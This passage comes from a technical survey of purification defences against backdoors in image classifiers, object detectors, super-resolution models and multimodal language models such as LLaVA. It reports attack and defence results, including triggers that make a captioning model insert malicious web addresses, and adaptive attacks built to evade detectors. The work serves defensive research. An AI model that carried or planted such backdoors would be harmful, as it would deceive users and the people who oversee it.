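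Smooth perturbations can lower accuracy even more. *TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak, an attack that makes low-frequency changes and tries to keep the picture looking similar to the original. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser. Two newer purifiers, including the one *TARO* proposes, were substantially more robust. The direct test used only 64 pictures, with results averaged over three trials.

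None of these attacks involves a backdoor. The classifier is clean, and the attacker computes the perturbation against the purifier. A backdoor attacker has to plant the trigger before knowing which purifier the user will choose, but also controls part of the classifier's training. In the ZIP test, the attacker didn't need to backpropagate through the diffusion model, because running it forwards and training on the results was enough. The difficulties that *DiffAttack* had to overcome may therefore protect less against backdoors.

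### A purifier with its own backdoor

Defenders usually download a diffusion model, because training one is expensive, and assume that it has learned only natural images. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if someone has tampered with that model. Its attack, DIFF2, leaves the classifier clean and puts the backdoor in the diffusion model. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that misleads classifiers much as an adversarial perturbation does. An ordinary diffusion model removes this pattern, but the backdoored one has learned to restore it.

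On CIFAR-10, 10.4% of triggered images received the target label after ordinary purification, compared with 78.4% after purification with the backdoored purifier. Clean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 86.3% to 84.5%, so a user who measured both would hardly notice the change. Raising the number of noise steps from 25 to 125 did not help, as the attack success rate stayed around 78% in a test that counted any wrong label as a success.

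The attack's success depends on how well the attacker guesses the type of classifier. A trigger tuned on three substitute classifiers succeeded 78.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a trigger tuned on one. Against a vision transformer, a different type of network, the trigger tuned on one substitute succeeded 10.4% of the time, no better than chance. Including a transformer among the substitutes raised this to 36.5%.

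An attacker can do this without publishing a diffusion model. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pictures used to fine-tune a clean diffusion model, 74.9% of attacks caused a wrong label. When they poisoned 0.3%, 41.5% did. This is a concern for purifiers of specialised images, because Shi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning ZIP's diffusion model for such images.

Li and colleagues assessed four defences:

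- Keeping the purified picture within 8/255 of the input left the ASR at 85.6%, since the trigger is already in the input. It also reduced accuracy on adversarial examples to 33.4%.
- Training the classifier on adversarial examples cut the targeted ASR on a ResNet-50 to 10.0%, with a clean accuracy of about 80%. An attacker who expected this, and used a stronger trigger, raised the ASR to 28.1%.
- Elijah, a detector of backdoored diffusion models, looks for triggers in the random noise from which such models generate pictures. Li and colleagues argue that it would miss DIFF2, whose trigger is in the input picture.
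- Their own test adds so much noise to clean pictures that little of them remains, denoises them and checks the classifier's labels. A backdoored model tends to produce pictures that receive the target label, so the labels vary less.

Li and colleagues tried the last test on ten clean and ten backdoored models. It separated the two groups well when the attacker had a target label, but the groups overlapped when the attacker would accept any wrong label. They expect the test to miss triggers that do not mislead the classifier by themselves, and describe it as promising but not a full defence.

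Li and colleagues demonstrated the DIFF2 backdoor in DiffPure-type purifiers paired with a clean classifier. They did not test it in the setting of ZIP or SemPurify, or combine a backdoored purifier with a backdoored classifier. The attack might not transfer unchanged to ZIP, because ZIP starts from pure noise, whereas DIFF2 concentrates on the small amounts of noise that DiffPure uses.

### The defenders' replies

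Defenders can reply that a trigger strong enough to survive purification will be easy to see. DIFF2 offers some support for this. Shrinking the trigger from 32×32 to 16×16 pixels cut the attack success rate from about 80% to about 10%, and fainter patterns also worked less well. While developing SampDetox, Yang and colleagues also found that the triggers most resistant to noise were all conspicuous.

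However, a trigger's visibility helps the defender only if someone looks at the image, and a purifier runs automatically. Some visible triggers, such as glasses, also don't look suspicious. The trigger that Xiang and colleagues made inside Stable Diffusion is meant to be invisible, and it still survived DataElixir in most cases. Visibility is a more serious problem for the attacker during training, when someone may inspect the images.

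There is better evidence that surviving triggers become unreliable. In the adaptive test of ZIP, fewer than a quarter of attacks succeeded when the user did not purify, so the attacker has to know that the user will run ZIP. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary triggers in place of the pattern that misleads classifiers. A 5×5 patch still reached a targeted attack success rate of 73.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and the diffusion model's training often collapsed. A blended trigger reached only 20.1%.

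Using more noise is another possible response. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that longer diffusion made classifiers more robust on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. Kang and colleagues found that a moderate diffusion length worked best under their attack. Both results concern adversarial examples. Against DIFF2, more noise made little difference.

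Defenders also point to the computation needed to attack a diffusion purifier. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attempt used about 2,000 GPU hours to train a network to imitate the purifier, but the network apparently failed to capture how much the purifier's output varied. A second attack succeeded after two days on two A100 GPUs. These figures are for adversarial examples, and the backdoor attack on ZIP needed much less computation.

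### Designing an adequate adaptive test

A serious evaluation would start with triggers chosen to violate the natural-image assumption, including a pattern optimised to be smooth, a real object photographed in the scene, and a trigger adjusted to leave a strong remnant after purification.

The attacker should also try more than one strategy. *GARD* (2026), which repairs models that match images with text, simulates two attackers. One trains the backdoor to work after a simulated run of the defence, and the other tries to weaken the signals that guide the defence. Both had an ASR of at least 97.0% before the defence, so their failure afterwards can't be due to a weak backdoor. In a similar test of an image purifier, the first attacker would train on the purifier's output, and the second would try to fool whatever part of the purifier locates or measures the trigger.

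A diffusion purifier gives a different result on every run, so tests need to account for randomness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests adversarial changes to pages that AI agents process. It scores three perturbations of each page with fresh noise (one pixel-level, one low-frequency and one made without knowledge of the defence) and takes the worst result. Under this test, robust accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A backdoor test could similarly try several triggers, repeat the purification and report how often each trigger works.

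Researchers should also show that their attack is strong enough to expose a weak defence. Some attacks run the purifier normally but ignore it when calculating which pixels to change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this shortcut works well against blur and JPEG, which change a picture little, but poorly against diffusion purifiers. An attack that fails for this reason does not show whether the defence works. Running the same attack on a deliberately weakened purifier first would help, as would reporting the computing time allowed.

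The test should treat the purifier's diffusion model, any tagger and any fine-tuning data as possible targets. For every attack, researchers should also report the trigger's visibility and its success rate without purification. These measurements would show whether triggers that survive purification do become conspicuous or unreliable.

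## Does purification work beyond image classification?

A classifier only has to return the right label, so a purifier can move a dog, redraw its fur and smear the grass behind it, and the prediction is still correct if the label is "dog". In the 2026 comparison by Yu and colleagues, ShrinkPad changed clean images so much that their structural similarity to the originals averaged only 0.15 out of 1, but the classifiers still labelled more than half of them correctly on average.

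Models for other tasks need image details that a classification label doesn't depend on. A detector has to locate the edges of each object, a super-resolution model has to reproduce texture, and a model that answers questions about a diagram may need to read one small number in a corner.

### CLIP-style encoders

CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers and matches those that lie close together. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a beagle". The BadCLIP attack uses an invisible perturbation as its trigger and plants its backdoor during prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a new task by training the prompts instead of the whole network. Yu and colleagues tested six purifiers against BadCLIP on Caltech101, which covers everyday objects, and OxfordPets, which sorts cats and dogs by breed. Each cell gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

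| Purifier | Caltech101 | OxfordPets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 98.3 / 2.6 | 96.0 / 99.3 / 5.5 |
| ShrinkPad | 91.7 / 0.9 / 91.0 | 93.4 / 47.9 / 51.3 |
| BDMAE | 86.2 / 35.6 / 58.0 | 86.8 / 49.3 / 49.0 |
| ZIP | 90.7 / 1.1 / 90.7 | 90.2 / 5.7 / 90.4 |
| DataElixir | 90.4 / 0.3 / 91.3 | 95.0 / 6.3 / 91.4 |
| SampDetox | 90.6 / 0.3 / 91.2 | 89.3 / 4.1 / 92.1 |
| SemPurify | 91.3 / 0.2 / 91.3 | 93.4 / 3.2 / 93.3 |

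All four diffusion-based purifiers recovered at least 90% of the true labels. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because the model's output is still a label and diffusion purifiers work best against faint perturbations. ZIP lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points on OxfordPets but only 1.3 on Caltech101, probably because breeds differ in small details of coat and face. ShrinkPad worked on one dataset and failed about half the time on the other, and the paper does not explain why. BadCLIP is the only attack on CLIP in the comparison, so these results may not hold for visible triggers.

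### Super-resolution

A super-resolution model turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. With the backdoor from *I2I Backdoor*, a triggered input makes the model output the attacker's picture instead, in this case a black bug pattern. Yu and colleagues could not count correct labels, so they used structural similarity to define two measures:

- Clean similarity compares the model's output for a purified clean picture with the true high-resolution picture. Higher is better.
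- Poison similarity compares its output for a purified triggered picture with the attacker's target. Lower is better.

| Purifier | Clean similarity | Poison similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BDMAE | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ZIP | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| DataElixir | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| SampDetox | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SemPurify | 0.78 | 0.20 |

SemPurify did best on both measures, but it still lowered clean similarity from 0.89 to 0.78. BDMAE damaged clean outputs the most, although it lost very little clean accuracy on small images in the classification tests. Half of its search for a trigger relies on changes in the predicted label, and a super-resolution model doesn't output labels.

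Poison similarity has the same weakness as ASR, because a ruined output also looks unlike the attacker's target. The paper doesn't report an equivalent of PA, which would compare the output for a triggered picture with the correct high-resolution picture. It also doesn't report poison similarity for a model without a backdoor. Unrelated pictures rarely score exactly zero, so without that baseline, 0.20 could mean that the attack is gone or that traces of it remain. The test set, Set14, has only 14 pictures.

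Using SemPurify to protect a super-resolution model may also be unnecessary, because its restoring model, SeeSR, is already a super-resolution system. A defender who trusts SeeSR could use it to enlarge the pictures and discard the suspect model.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which must be at least 0.5. A box 30 pixels wide can therefore be shifted sideways by at most 10 pixels, which leaves the two boxes sharing 20 of the 40 columns they cover. Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, averaged over the classes.

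Attackers can make an object detector mislabel objects, miss them, or report objects that do not exist. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, many classification defences work less well or fail when used unchanged on object detectors, though removing and refilling suspicious regions has worked against patches.

*ODPure* supports its case against purifying at one fixed strength with a disappearance attack on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. A medium blur cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 34.5%, but mAP was only 42.8%, compared with 52.4% before the defence in the main results. (The text gives a starting value of 78.3%, which doesn't fit the other COCO figures.) Artificial snow preserved mAP and hardly affected the attack. Objects lost detail at a similar rate under most corruptions, whereas the trigger was very sensitive to some and almost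 immune to others. ODPure relies on this difference:

1. Make 45 corrupted copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at three strengths each.
2. Restore every copy with a pretrained model based on Stable Diffusion.
3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and pool the boxes for each class.
4. Group boxes that lie close together, discard groups with too few boxes to count as agreement, and keep the most confident box from each remaining group.

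The distance between two boxes is

D = (1 − IoU) + √((Δx² + Δy²)/2)

where Δx and Δy are the distances between their centres as shares of the picture's width and height. Boxes count as neighbours up to a distance of 0.5, and a group needs about ten of them. This is a low bar, since ten copies are fewer than a quarter of the 45. It helps to bring back an object that the trigger hides in most copies, but a false box that appears in ten copies also gets through. Because the method groups each class separately, an animal labelled "dog" in 30 copies and "person" in 15 could end up with both labels.

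These are the COCO results for two detectors and a chequered trigger, in percent.

| Attack | Detector | Clean mAP | Attacked, mAP | ASR | ODPure, mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | YOLOv5 | 52.8 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong label | Faster R-CNN | 49.7 | 6.3 | 91.9 | 47.0 | 16.3 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 50.9 | 50.3 | 81.7 | 51.4 | 28.0 |
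| False object | YOLOv5 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 99.8 | 54.4 | 0.0 |
| False object | Faster R-CNN | 48.9 | 49.1 | 95.4 | 49.5 | 0.0 |

ODPure restored mAP to within three points of the clean value in every case. It removed all the false objects, perhaps partly because the attack that creates them used a 15×15 trigger, while the other two attacks used 29×29. About a quarter of the disappearance attacks still succeeded, although some of these may be cases where the detector would have missed the person anyway.

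The results for ZIP show most clearly that damage from purification can affect classification less than object detection. Against the wrong-label attack on YOLOv5, ZIP cut ASR to 2.8%, almost as low as ODPure, but mAP reached only 30.6% because ZIP also damaged much of the scene. On Imagenette, ZIP's PA was only about seven points below the undefended clean accuracy, while the corresponding gap on YOLOv5 was 22 points.

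Restoration seems to matter more than the number of copies. Against the disappearance attack on COCO, one medium blur followed by restoration gave an ASR of 30.0% and an mAP of 51.5%, close to the full method's results. Without restoration, voting over all 45 copies left ASR at 94.5%. The extra copies helped more on VOC, a smaller collection of scenes, where they cut ASR from 37.4% to 20.8%. The single blur was the most effective of those tested, and a defender facing an unknown trigger couldn't have known to choose it.

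The chequered trigger favours purification because blur and restoration tend to destroy fine patterns. On COCO, 38.5% to 70.9% of attacks with a solid white patch survived, as did 12.0% to 34.9% of those with a Poké Ball sticker. The paper says ODPure reduces the success of the white patch by over 60%, but its tables show no reduction that large. It calls both triggers adaptive attacks, but the attacker only chose a different pattern and did not train the detector on purified pictures.

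ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090, which is far too slow for a moving car. It is much better suited to offline checks, as the paper also suggests.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about a picture or writes a caption for it, so the attacker's target is a piece of text rather than a label. *BadToken* describes two versions of this attack. Substitution changes one word, such as "red" to "green" in a description of a traffic light, and addition appends a phrase, such as a malicious web address. The table shows ASR in percent for captions by the model LLaVA, before and after ZIP, with 100 pictures per test.

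| Trigger | Substitution, before | After ZIP | Addition, before | After ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80 | 71 | 41 | 35 |
| Patch | 99 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Watermark | 94 | 39 | 96 | 37 |
| Logo | 98 | 22 | 100 | 35 |

ZIP stopped none of these attacks, and the patch worked every time in the addition attack. The noise results are weak evidence about purification, because that backdoor often activated without its trigger. In the substitution test, the model produced the attacker's word for 56% of clean pictures before ZIP and 73% after it.

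ZIP's effectiveness also depends on the kind of picture. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ZIP on four tasks, using a small black square in the middle of each picture as the trigger. On LLaVA, ASR fell from 99.9% to 5.8% for questions about satellite images, but only from 87.9% to 68.0% for questions about abstract diagrams. Black squares are normal in diagrams, so ZIP's diffusion model may be less likely to remove them. For captions of everyday photographs, ASR fell from 82.8% to 6.6%, but the quality score on clean pictures dropped from 71.0 to 36.9. ZIP hardly changed caption quality in the *BadToken* tests, which used different scores and compared the captions with text from GPT-4o.

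Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaVA's adapter, the small network that connects its image encoder to its language model, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for three of their six attacks.

| Purifier | Questions (VQAv2): patch | Blended | WaNet | Captions (COCO): patch | Blended | WaNet |
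|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Blur | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 84.8 | 97.3 | 99.2 |
| Flip, shrink and rotate | 82.8 | 97.7 | 92.6 | 31.3 | 87.5 | 59.4 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 | 100 | 99.2 | 27.0 | 96.1 | 98.8 |
| SampDetox | 94.5 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 40.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| ZIP | 80.5 | 84.8 | 7.0 | 34.3 | 65.2 | 5.9 |

Apart from ZIP against WaNet, every purifier let many attacks through. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token influences the answer. In a backdoored LLaVA, the trigger's tokens draw attention away from the user's question. When they spread the attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were intact. Distorting the pixels weakened the backdoor in CLIP but had little effect on the one in LLaVA.

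The attention experiment is convincing about how the backdoor works, but less convincing about why purification fails. The triggers were harder to remove than those in most classification tests. The patch was 30 pixels wide, and the blended trigger was Hello Kitty at 20% opacity. Yu and colleagues used a 9-pixel patch on large pictures and a cartoon at 10% opacity. Half of the training examples carried a trigger, compared with 5% in Yu's tests. Zhang and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates, but only with their own defence. Results also varied widely between models. With a patch trigger, 28.3% of attacks survived ZIP on InstructBLIP and 98.1% on Qwen2-VL.

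Purification can even set off these backdoors on clean pictures. With a sample-specific trigger on VQAv2, combining a flip, shrink and rotation reduced the answer score on clean pictures from 65.5 to 9.4. In a similar case on another dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the model often gave the attacker's phrase when no trigger was present.

Their own method, CleanSight, does not alter the picture. It measures how much attention goes to the picture relative to the question, compares this with the values for 200 clean examples, and blocks the picture tokens that receive too much. ASR was at most 4.7% in the main tests and 7.4% against attackers who trained the backdoor to hide its effect on attention. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes after the image encoder, by changing the encoder's output. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked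 Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the weights, by removing the few directions of change that a brief fine-tuning on clean data does not share. All three methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send pictures to a service can't use them.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about triggers in classifiers mostly hold for other models. ZIP left WaNet's ASR between 2% and 7% on LLaVA across four datasets, much as it had on classifiers. BDMAE again missed triggers that cover the whole image, and solid patches again survived restoration better than fine patterns.

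A purifier's performance on image classification does not predict its performance on other tasks. SampDetox had the lowest average ASR of the six purifiers on CIFAR-10, but on VQAv2 the ASR of every attack stayed above 94%. A small loss of clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a purifier preserves bounding boxes or captions, as ZIP's results on COCO and everyday photographs show. SemPurify has the best record on classifiers, CLIP and super-resolution, but Yu and colleagues did not test it on detectors or multimodal language models, where ZIP, the most similar method, did worst.
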